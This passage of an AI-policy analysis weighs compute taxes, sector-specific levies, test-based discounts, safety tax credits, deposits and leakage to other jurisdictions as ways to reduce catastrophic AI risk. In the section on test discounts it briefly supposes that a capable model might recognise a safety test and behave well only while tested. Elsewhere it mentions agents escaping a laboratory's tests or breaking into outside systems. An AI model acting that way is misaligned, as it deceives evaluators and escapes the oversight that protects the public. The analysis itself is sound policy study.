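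A modest discount can have the opposite effect. The rival is still in the race, so the favoured developer buys more of both kinds of compute, and unless θ is low, its performance grows more than its safety. As the price it pays for compute falls, the chance of a safe outcome drops at first and recovers only once the discount is very large, so a government that can afford only a partial discount might do better to offer none.

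Suppose instead that one developer gets more performance from the same compute than its rival, and the government can offer either of them compute at half price. When safety gets much harder as performance rises (high θ), the paper finds that favouring the stronger developer is safer, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on it. But at the highest values of θ, giving no discount is safest. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and favouring the stronger one can force the weaker one to cut corners on safety.

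This complicates the case for a levy that charges only the leader, such as the rising threshold Lester suggested. Taxing only the leader shifts relative prices in the same direction as subsidizing its rival, and when θ is fairly high, that shift narrows the lead and intensifies the race. The higher overall price pushes in the opposite direction, so the net effect is unclear. A developer beyond the tax's reach would gain the same kind of advantage as the untaxed rival.

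Jensen and colleagues find that favouring the more cautious developer is reliably safe only if both its rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve than it does and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one. Helping the cautious developer makes its rival compromise on safety to keep up, whereas a less worried developer with a comfortable lead can put some effort into safety, and its cautious rival won't compromise as much to catch it.

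### How safety work scales

These results come from solving the model by computer and checking each claim at a range of sample points, so they are patterns rather than proven theorems. The model doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, although a heavy tax might well drive some out. Compute is the only input, so a developer can't respond by hiring more safety researchers. The size of the prize is also fixed. If developers value powerful AI for its own sake, the result about very large subsidies no longer strictly holds, because the favoured developer would keep building after its rival had fallen behind.

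Nobody appears to have measured θ, which is the biggest gap. A lot of evidence supports the power law for performance. For safety, Jensen and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 on language models, which found that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scaled similarly with model size. If that held for all safety work, θ might be low and a compute tax could do harm. But a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests is weak evidence about whether people could keep control of a system that outperforms them.

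More recent models make different assumptions about how productive safety work is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest rises with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety work as unknown, which is probably more defensible.

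People therefore disagree about the effect of a price rise largely because they disagree about alignment. Someone who thinks that each step in capability makes AI much harder to control (a high θ) should expect more expensive compute to help, while someone who thinks that safety research mainly needs strong models and lots of compute to study them should worry that the tax would leave it short of both.

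### Time as an ingredient of safety

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers all choose once, so having longer to think doesn't by itself improve anything. Gan assumes that some safety learning happens without dedicated compute, which makes going slower valuable in itself. Gan's numbers start from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that is best for the three companies together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. If the race continued but every company had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

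Those figures depend on the assumption about free learning, but they suggest that a compute tax could reduce risk through delay even if every developer neglects safety. The delay would be short, however. In the model, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research postpones the end of the period from 18 months to 22.1, and a tax that halved research compute throughout would have the same effect. Even a cut to a quarter would postpone the end only to about 27 months. This is because progress rises with the square root of research compute, and the supply of chips doubles every six months, so a slower developer soon has more hardware. By Gan's estimate of how much an extra month reduces risk, a four-month delay would lower the 75% risk to about 65% at best.

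Gan also gives two reasons why racing labs go too fast. They don't bear the danger they create for each other, and finishing earlier takes business from rivals. A levy equal to that danger would correct only the first. Gan's figures imply that such a levy would close between 60% and 70% of the gap between the racing risk and the coordinated one if the racing risk is 75%, and about 81% if it is 25%. However, the coordinated risk used as the benchmark accounts only for the companies' own losses and leaves out everyone else's.

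The effect on safety may also depend on the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also raises the chance of doom once a firm gets there, unless there are fewer firms than a critical number, in which case the chance falls because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Only a handful of developers are at the frontier, so a tax on compute may make doom more likely, although the critical number depends on inputs that nobody knows.

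A price rise might also have no effect unless it is large. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each race or pause, and finds that racing can remain a stable outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. Each firm races because the other does, so a small charge lowers both firms' profits without giving either a reason to pause first.

### Sanctions and rewards in a simulated race

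A tax on compute charges developers whether or not they take safety precautions. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates a race in which the penalty applies only to developers that skip precautions. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. In each round, a developer either takes precautions or skips them, and skipping them lets it move faster, for example 1.5 times as fast.

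Suppose a developer that skips precautions has a 60% chance of losing everything in a disaster. Ignoring small running costs and sales, two careful developers share the prize and earn about 50 each per round. If only one is careful, the careless one finishes sooner and takes the whole prize, earning about 60 even after allowing for the risk. If both are careless, each earns about 30. Both do better when both are careful, but each can earn more by skipping precautions while the other takes them, and over time more developers become careless.

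At this speed advantage, the conflict exists when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions without any outside pressure. Below 33%, skipping them is better for the developers as a group, because the extra speed is worth more than the occasional loss. (The model counts no harm to anybody outside the race, so a catastrophe that hurt the public would lower that threshold.)

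Han and colleagues then let careful developers slow down careless ones, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them, or reward other careful developers. Either action also slows the developer who takes it. Developers apply these measures to each other and no money changes hands, although Jensen and colleagues describe them as government taxes and subsidies. Sanctions reduce carelessness in the middle range even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. Sanctions that slow the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress risk-taking below 33%, where it was worthwhile. Rewards avoid that mistake, but in the middle range they beat sanctions only when they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer while the level of risk is unknown, and that sanctions are stronger once people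 know it is high.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows the same trade-off in terms of money, using a model of a company that supplies an AI model and the firms that build products on it. Fines raise spending on safety without using public funds, but they lower profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but require public funds.

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that a weak minimum standard can leave a product less safe than no standard. If the law sets a minimum only for the firm that adapts a model, the original developer can do less for safety and let that firm make up the difference. The product ends up less safe only when the minimum is at or below the level of safety that the two firms would have reached without it.

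### How much buyers respond to the price

The tax will do little to change spending on safety if developers barely respond to it. If each 1% rise in the price of compute cuts its use by 0.5%, doubling the price leaves about 71% of the original use. If each 1% rise cuts use by 1%, about half remains, and if it cuts use by 2%, about a quarter remains.

There is little evidence on which of these is closest to the truth. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that small developers building prototypes will be very sensitive to price, users of consumer chatbots less so, and companies with AI built into their software or machines hardly at all, but it gives no estimates. Past market data can't answer the question either. H100 chips stayed sold out even as rental prices rose, but demand was growing at the same time, and nobody knows how much more buyers would have used at the old price.

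In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a tax halved the compute a company could buy, the company would reach each level of compute about six months later at Anthropic's growth rate, or seven to eight months later at OpenAI's.

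A chip shortage may also prevent the tax from raising the price that developers pay. Suppose a million chips are for rent and buyers will take all of them at $2.74 an hour. A tax of $1 an hour on every buyer doesn't change the number of chips, and the owners would rather accept a lower rent than leave them idle. The rent falls to $1.74, so developers still pay $2.74 in all and use just as much compute as before. The owners bear the tax, which reduces computing only later, when lower rents lead companies to build fewer chips and data centers. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a general tax could raise a lot of money for a year or two without slowing developers down.

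A tax on frontier training alone would have an effect sooner. Chip owners could rent to untaxed users at close to the old price, so they would have no reason to absorb the tax, and chips would move from large training runs to other work.

To stop a training run, the tax also has to outweigh what the developer expects to gain from it. If a run raises a developer's chance of winning a $1 trillion market by one percentage point, it is worth $10 billion to the developer, and a tax that raises its cost from $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion won't change the decision to go ahead. The tax would have to reach $8.6 billion, about six times the cost of the compute, before the developer gave up the run.

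### Falling costs against a fixed tax

AI also gets cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A tax that doubled the later cost would raise it to 0.08 cents, still less than a three-hundredth of the January 2025 cost.

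If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it halves in a little over three months, so customers facing a tax that doubles the price today will after that time be paying what they paid before the tax. The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, and more slowly later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study of benchmark prices, estimates that prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

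| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Months to offset a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 3.2 |
| Roodman and Bye, when a score is new | 75-fold | 1.9 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 5.4 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5-fold to 10-fold | 5.2 to 3.6 |

To keep the price of a given ability from falling, the government would have to raise the tax continually. If the untaxed price fell 13-fold each year, the tax would have to be 12 times the untaxed price after one year and 168 times after two.

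Falling prices don't fully offset the tax. In every later month the price is still twice what it would have been without the tax, so people use less AI than they otherwise would. In effect, the tax delays each price cut by about three months. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and that part of the fall in price may come from companies giving up an early premium rather than from better technology.

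Falling costs matter less to a frontier developer, which wants the best model it can afford. A tax that doubles the price of compute doubles the cost of its next training run, even if matching the abilities of older models has become cheap. The tax therefore burdens frontier companies most, and its effect on the companies behind them fades quickly.

### What banks did when governments taxed one of their risks

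Governments have taxed risk before. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many countries introduced levies on bank borrowing, hoping to make bank failures less likely. A bank that relies on borrowed money has little of its own to absorb a loss.

Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2013) found in *Can Taxes Tame The Banks* that European banks responded to taxes on borrowing by borrowing less, as intended, but also by buying riskier assets. The drop in risk from borrowing less clearly outweighed the added risk from those assets at banks with plenty of capital, but the two cancelled out exactly at banks with little capital.

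For example, a bank with $100 of assets and $5 of its own money fails if its assets lose more than 5% of their value. Because of the levy, it replaces $1 of debt with its own money, so it can survive a 6% loss. If it also moves into assets whose prices swing 20% more widely, a 6% loss becomes as likely as a 5% loss was before, so the bank pays a smaller levy but is just as likely to fail.

The version published in 2019, *Can taxes tame the banks*, adds that any fall in total risk was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability.

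An AI developer has similar options. It can train a smaller model, pay less tax, and then release the model sooner, test it for fewer weeks or let its agents run with less supervision. Cutting tests would reduce its tax further, since tests also use compute. The comparison with banks is limited, because banks have well-developed markets in which to buy extra risk, and nobody knows how readily a developer would make up for a smaller model by releasing it sooner. But a developer under pressure from its rivals has the same motive to take risks as a bank with little capital, and a flat levy would tax only its use of compute.

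## Charges that vary with use and precautions

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^27 FLOP. One spends $2 billion to guard the model's weights, test it for months and supervise its agents. The other skips all of this. The careful run adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster, and the careless run adds a 13 in 10,000 chance. A flat levy of $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP charges each developer $3.5 billion.

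| | Careless developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $6.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of precautions | None | $2 billion |
| Levy plus precautions, flat charge | $3.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Levy plus precautions, charge equal to expected harm | $6.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The flat rate is right on average, because it raises $7 billion from two runs whose expected harm totals $7 billion. But the careful developer spends $2 billion on precautions and gets no reduction in its charge. If the charge equaled expected harm, the same precautions would reduce it by $6 billion, so even a developer that cared only about money would take them.

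A government could vary the charge by what people use a model for, or by what the developer does to make it safe.

### A different tax for each sector

The most careful analysis of charges that vary by use is *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). It models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage every year, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

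Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none will come. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster and, if one is coming, an average wait of 20 years. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. With their illustrative numbers, this takes about 40 years. Without regulation, companies would adopt it faster because they bear only part of the damage.

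The tax that corrects this in a given sector is

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × output ÷ (ρ − g)

- μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, 20% at the start.
- λ is the yearly chance that it arrives, if it is coming at all, 5%.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, one half.
- δ is the yearly damage to society after a disaster, between one and five times the sector's output.
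- γ is the part of that damage that the company bears itself.
- ρ is the discount rate, 4%, and g is the growth rate of the new technology, 2.6%. Dividing by the difference adds up the damage in all later years.

Suppose that customer service and power grid control are sectors of equal size, and that companies in both would bear damage equal to their own output. The dates below follow from the paper's formulas.

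| | Customer service | Power grids |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage after a disaster | 2 × output | 5 × output |
| Correct tax after 20 quiet years | 15% of output | 60% of output |
| Correct tax after 40 quiet years | 6% of output | 23% of output |
| Companies switch, no tax | Year 18 | Year 18 |
| Companies switch, correct taxes | Year 29 | Year 43 |
| Companies switch, best uniform tax | Year 38 | Year 38 |

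A uniform tax can't make the two sectors switch at different times, because their companies face the same private costs and respond to the tax in the same way. At best, it can be set for the average damage across both. Customer service then switches nine years too late, and power grids switch five years too early.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can reach the best outcome only if the sectors that would harm society most are also the ones whose companies would suffer most. Companies then adopt AI in the right order without the tax, which only has to slow them down. But the order can easily be wrong. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so they would be among the first to adopt AI.

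The alternative, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free to use it. In an appendix to the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider the case in which companies would adopt the technology in exactly the reverse of the right order. Any uniform tax high enough to keep out the dangerous sectors then keeps out the safe ones too, so the best uniform tax keeps every sector from using the technology until a certain date and then lets them all use it. A ban on all sectors until that date would have the same effect, and a ban on only the most dangerous sectors may do better.

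The two policies work best together. In the example, a uniform tax that holds both sectors back until year 29, along with a ban on use in power grids until year 43, gets both dates right. Officials still need to know roughly how much damage each sector could do.

### Faster progress and slower adoption

In the paper's model, a technology that improves faster may deserve slower adoption. If g is 3.8% instead of 2.6%, adoption takes almost 60 years to reach every sector. Damage grows with capability, so a sector that can't switch back suffers more each year. Waiting a few years also sacrifices less relative to what is at stake, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. In the tax formula, ρ − g falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes the tax seven times as large a share of output.

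The opposite holds in the early years. By the same formulas, the safest sectors should start after about nine years instead of 18, because the faster technology overtakes the old one sooner. The faster technology's best path falls behind only after about 22 years.

The result depends on how damage grows with the technology's capability. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that it reverses if a disaster does a fixed amount of damage however capable the technology is, or in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. A more capable hacking tool probably does more harm, which fits the main model. Extinction is closer to the fixed case, because everyone dies however capable the system is. A more capable system may be more likely to cause extinction, but the model doesn't account for that.

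The numbers of years shouldn't guide policy directly. The 20% starting chance is double a survey median for existential risk, yet the damage in the model is at most five times a sector's output, which is far short of extinction. The formula also doesn't work if growth exceeds the discount rate. But it does show how a levy should change over time. The tax eventually falls to zero only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows (λ greater than g), and if the technology grows faster, the rate should keep rising.

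The main dispute is about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that many harms appear only in real use, so people may learn nothing by waiting. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each period. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, people can stop if it is and continue if it isn't. The 70% chance of continuing safely is worth 0.63 if the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as the first, so trying the technology gains 0.43 on average. If nobody could undo the adoption, trying it would lose 0.38.

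This is a good argument for low rates on ordinary uses, where people notice mistakes and companies can correct them. It gives little support for low rates on frontier training, because nobody can undo the worst outcomes. Gans observes that worries about catastrophe mostly concern future general AI, and applies the argument to more familiar harms such as misinformation and lost jobs.

### Sectors and general-purpose models

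Acemoglu and Lensman cite the EU's proposed AI Act as a precedent because it set different rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. Those rules can apply to the company that deploys a system, which knows how the system is used. A tax could also fall on that company and vary with use, so that a power company would pay more per token than a call centre.

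However, the same model serves both, so customers could evade the higher rate. A power company, for example, could buy its tokens at the lower rate through an office-software reseller. To prevent this, the developer or the tax office would have to check how customers use the model by reading their requests or inspecting their systems.

The most dangerous uses also don't belong to any sector. Someone planning an attack won't register for the pathogen rate, and a biology student may ask many of the same questions. A training run has no customer whose sector could set the rate, and neither does an agent that escapes from a laboratory's own tests. Faivre and Cen suggest classifying firms by what they advertise, which would stop a company from selling an "AI product" to customers and calling it ordinary software on its tax return. That may help to settle who owes an AI tax, but not which rate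 they should pay, because no company advertises that its product can design pathogens.

A rate based on permissions might work better than one based on industries. The charge could be higher when an agent may act without human approval, when it has open access to the internet, or when a customer gets a version without the usual biology safeguards. An inspector can check these settings without deciding which industry a request belongs to, and they are a better guide to catastrophic risk than the customer's line of business. However, a thief who stole the weights could change all of these settings.

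### Lower rates for models that pass tests

Faivre and Cen describe a discount or exemption for models that do well on public safety benchmarks. They warn that firms may do well on the benchmarks while barely changing the underlying risk.

Suppose half of all models are careless and half careful, as in the example above, and that a test passes 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones. The average expected harm is then $1.1 billion for a model that passes and $5.9 billion for one that fails, so the government sets those as the two rates. Because the test makes mistakes, a developer can expect to pay $1.6 billion with precautions and $5.4 billion without them. Precautions therefore save the developer $3.8 billion, well above their $2 billion cost.

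Developers could learn to pass the test without being safer. A careless developer with a 10% chance of passing could submit 12 slightly different versions of its model and have a 72% chance that at least one passes, if the results are independent. It could also train the model on similar questions, or submit a cautious version and release a less cautious one. A capable model might recognise the test and behave well only while being tested.

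Once 70% of careless models pass, a careless developer's expected bill falls to $2.5 billion. Real precautions now save a developer only $1 billion, so developers stop taking them. If everyone becomes careless, a model that passes does $6.5 billion of expected harm, and its developer pays $1.1 billion. The government sees only a rising pass rate, as it would if models were getting safer.

Officials could correct the rates if they noticed, but that wouldn't restore the incentive to take precautions, because the test would no longer separate safe models from unsafe ones well enough to support a large discount. If 70% of careless models pass, the correct rates are $3.1 billion for a pass and $5 billion for a fail, and precautions save a developer less than $0.4 billion on average.

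Much therefore depends on who runs the test. A developer knows its own models best but also has the most to gain from a pass. A private auditor may lose clients if it fails their models. A government laboratory has neither conflict of interest, but it needs skilled staff, access to the model and enough computing power to test it thoroughly. It would also have to keep some test questions secret, limit resubmissions and retest models after release. The developer would repay the discount if a later version failed.

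The danger that Jensen and colleagues found in subsidising one favoured developer is smaller here, because its rival can qualify for the discount too.

### Tax credits for safety research

A government could pay developers to take precautions instead of charging those who don't. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, which matters to a country afraid of falling behind China. They report that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

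The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives a more detailed version of the credit in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). The credit would cover 25% of qualifying spending for companies that spend more than they did the year before, publish their findings and maintain a public safety policy. It would expire after ten years. ARI wanted Republicans to include it in the 2025 reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

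The rule about the previous year is easy to exploit. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year gets nothing, while one that alternates between zero and $200 million gets $50 million every second year for the same amount of research. If the credit covers only the increase, it is also a weak incentive for a company whose spending grows every year. The company gets 25 cents for an extra dollar of spending now but loses 25 cents next year because its baseline is higher, so at 8% interest it gains less than two cents. Congress's first research credit, passed in 1981, had a moving baseline with much the same flaw, and Congress replaced that baseline in 1989.

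A developer could qualify even more cheaply by renaming existing work. ARI's eight areas include data privacy and human-AI collaboration, which a company would pursue anyway to sell its products. A developer that relabelled $400 million of product research as safety research could claim up to $100 million without changing its work. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit and could consult technical agencies, but somebody would have to judge whether a given experiment was about safety. The publication rule helps because outside researchers could read the results and object.

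A more serious weakness is that the credit is based on how much a developer spends. In an earlier draft, which Narotzki reviewed for a tax-law blog, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel modeled the credit on the one for rare-disease drugs. A drug company must show a regulator that its drug works, and Narotzki acknowledges that AI safety has no such clear endpoint. A billion dollars spent on a safety method that fails would earn the same credit as a billion spent on one that works. That is acceptable for research, where failure is normal, but it means the credit can't replace a charge based on risk.

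A credit would do more if developers could set it against a risk levy. A company running at a loss would still owe the levy but may owe no income tax, so an ordinary credit would be worth nothing to it until it made a profit. If compute costs $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP and the levy adds another $1.40, refunding the levy on safety work would make compute for that work half the price of compute for other work. The refund would partly correct the problem in the race model, where a flat levy led developers to cut safety work along with other work, but it would also double the reward for labeling other work as safety work.

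### Deposits and bonds

A developer could instead pay a deposit before a training run and get it back if no harm follows. American law has required something similar of coal companies since 1977. They must post a bond before they mine and recover it after restoring the land. A deposit also gives the government the money before anything goes wrong. Under the recapture that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose, the government would have to collect from a company after a safety failure, when the company might have nothing left.

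For a catastrophe, though, the incentive is tiny unless the deposit is enormous. If the careless developer puts down $5 billion, its 13 in 10,000 chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of $6.5 million. The careful developer's expected loss is $0.5 million. Taking precautions therefore saves a developer $6 million, far less than the $2 billion they cost. For a developer's expected loss to match the expected harm, the deposit would have to equal the full $5 trillion in damage, which is more than any developer could raise.

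The deposit costs the developer money because it can't use those funds in the meantime. If its capital costs 8% a year and the government pays 4% interest, leaving $5 billion on deposit for five years costs about $1 billion. But both developers pay this, so the deposit works mostly as another flat charge. A refund is also weak evidence that a developer was careful, because the careless developer would get its money back more than 99.8% of the time.

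Deposits make more sense for warning signs that are common enough to observe, such as stolen weights or an agent that breaks into an outside system. Suppose the chance of such an event within five years is 20% for the careless developer and 2% for the careful one. With a $5 billion deposit, the careless developer's expected loss is $1 billion and the careful one's is $100 million. The $900 million difference is less than the total cost of the precautions, but it would cover the cheaper ones.

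The easiest way for a developer to keep its deposit is to hide the incident. To discourage this, the law could return most of the money to a developer that reports an incident promptly, and take all of it and impose a further fine if the developer conceals one. Somebody would have to investigate each case, decide whether the developer was responsible and judge how serious the incident was. Developers might also learn to avoid the listed incidents without becoming safer in other ways, for example by protecting the weights from thieves while letting agents run with less supervision inside the company. If the law returned the deposit after five years whatever happened, a developer could delay its riskiest uses of the model until it had the money back.

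### The inspection that accuracy requires

A flat levy on compute requires officials to count chip-hours. Even a flat charge on tokens would need up to three stages of audit under the plan by Irwin and colleagues. To vary the charge, officials would also have to determine what customers do with a model, how it behaves in tests, which research makes it safer and who was to blame for an incident. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxation because it can work without settling contested technical definitions, but a charge that closely tracks danger would lose most of that advantage.

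In the example at the start, the tax office charges one developer $6.5 billion and the other $0.5 billion. To do so, it has to know how likely each run is to cause a disaster, and an agency with that knowledge could simply order the careless developer to take the $2 billion of precautions. (An approval scheme would rely on the same knowledge.)

The charge still has some use once the inspectors are in place. If the same precautions would cost a developer $7 billion, it would pay the higher levy or drop the run, whereas an order might force it to spend more on precautions than they are worth. A charge that falls with every improvement also rewards a developer for going beyond the minimum. These benefits depend on measuring differences in danger, which is harder than deciding whether a model meets a single standard.

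A cheaper arrangement is to charge every large run the top rate and make the developer prove that it deserves a lower one. The developer has the best information and would pay for the tests, so the government would need to inspect only developers that applied for a reduction. But its inspectors would have to be good enough to reject bad evidence, and their decision could change the charge by up to $6 billion a run.

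## Displacement of AI work to other jurisdictions

A developer that can't win a lower rate may still avoid the levy by doing the work in a country that doesn't charge one, which economists call leakage. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call in June 2026, "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere."

How much displacement matters depends on where the harm falls. If Virginia taxes data centers because they strain the local grid, and a company builds in Brazil instead, the tax has achieved its purpose. But an AI system that escapes human control in Brazil threatens Virginians about as much as one that escapes in Virginia.

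In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) uses a similar distinction against people who say that the United States shouldn't regulate AI until China does. He points out that nobody would suspend the Clean Air Act until China passed one, because dirty air harms the people who live near it. Nor should the United States wait for China before regulating AI that commits fraud or trespass against Americans. Sunstein adds that American cuts in greenhouse gases help Americans even if no other country acts. That is true as long as the emissions don't simply move abroad, and a risk levy likewise depends on the AI work not moving abroad.

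### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose a levy cuts home activity by q units. A share ℓ of the cut moves abroad, and each unit that moves is k times as dangerous there as it was at home. Risk at home falls by q and risk abroad rises by q × ℓ × k, so

fall in total risk = q × (1 − ℓk)

If a levy stops ten domestic training runs and three of them move abroad, where each is twice as dangerous, those three add as much risk as six domestic runs. The levy then reduces global risk by the equivalent of four domestic runs, or 40% of the apparent reduction. If six move abroad, they add as much risk as twelve domestic runs, and the levy increases global risk.

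| Share that moves (ℓ) | Half as dangerous abroad | Equally dangerous | Twice as dangerous | Three times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 30% | 85% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | −20% | −80% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | −100% | −200% |

The table gives the share of the intended benefit that remains after some work moves abroad. That share falls to zero when ℓ reaches 1/k, so if foreign work is twice as dangerous as domestic work, the levy has no benefit once half of the work moves.

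Nobody has measured k. It is probably close to 1 when a company sends its own staff and methods to a foreign data center, though the model's weights may be easier to steal there. It could be much higher if the work passes to a secretive rival with weaker safeguards, or below 1 if the work moves to a country with stricter rules.

The formula assumes that risk is proportional to activity. If the danger lies in the first system to cross some threshold, a levy that ends nine small training runs and sends the largest one abroad has a leakage rate of 10% by count but leaves nearly all the risk in place. Conversely, if most of the work that moves is customer service and translation, ℓ may be high even though very little of the risk moves. The leakage rate that matters is the one for dangerous work, which general figures on data center investment don't show.

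Leakage also lowers the tax rate a country should charge when it acts alone. Suppose 10^18 FLOP of frontier training does $3.50 of expected harm. Stopping it at home prevents that harm, but if 30% of the training moves abroad and is twice as dangerous there, it does $2.10 of harm. The net reduction in harm is $1.40, so the corrective tax is $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP.

### Moving a training run

The levy would give developers a very strong reason to move to another jurisdiction. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A levy of $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP would add about $5 an hour for the same chip, far more than a company could save today by moving to where power is cheaper.

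A developer can also train a model abroad and serve customers from its home country, because the trained model is easy to transfer. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a fast commercial connection can send across the world in under 15 minutes.

Developers would have difficulty finding somewhere else to train. The earlier example run needs 100,000 chips for about ten months, and those chips draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A new site needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and either can take years. A company whose use of compute quadruples every year, roughly the growth Epoch AI found in Anthropic's spending, would be using eight times as much by the end of an 18-month wait. Few frontier developers would accept that delay to avoid a tax on this year's run. They would more likely pay the tax now and plan their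 next large site abroad. AI labs have also signed four- and five-year leases, which keep some of the work where it is.

Leakage would therefore start low and grow. A government that measured it after a year might conclude that the levy was not displacing AI work, even while companies were building data centers in other jurisdictions.

American security rules also limit where developers can move AI work. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the first controls drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. Large sales to the Gulf also need American approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Because the United States can refuse later shipments, it has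 some power over where the next large training run happens, and it could require the host country to charge the same levy.

### New data centers

Inference is easier to move than training. A reply crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second, often much less time than the model takes to write it, and small clusters already exist in many countries. Privacy laws and customers' contracts keep some inference domestic, but an ordinary request for a summary could run almost anywhere.

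*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) argues that production can move between countries more easily when it depends less on human workers, and that taxes or regulation may then drive it to places with looser rules. Data centers already employ few people once they are running. The paper treats a wider shift, in which AI does much of the work in strategic industries, as far from certain.

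*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, goes much further. It argues that a compute tax wouldn't slow AI globally and would only move investment elsewhere, which amounts to a leakage rate of 100%. Its evidence is that companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico because of opposition to data centers in the United States, and that the Emirates want to become a hub. This shows that companies have other options, but not how many would leave because of a tax. The article also says that the tax would raise the cost of AI for American firms and slow its adoption. But if all the work could move abroad at little cost, American customers could buy it from there and would hardly notice the tax, so the two objections can't both be entirely right.

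The best evidence on how tax affects the location of data centers comes from competition among American states. Ramzanali lists sales-tax exemptions and property-tax reductions among the subsidies for the AI boom. In 2019 Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that, without the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, 90% of the investment by companies that used it would have gone elsewhere. The exemption saved them only about 5% or 6% of the price of their equipment.

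That estimate suggests that a levy charged by a single state would push much of the taxed work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about a national levy, because a company that chooses Ohio over Virginia keeps the same currency, courts and access to chips, but would lose some of these by choosing Brazil.

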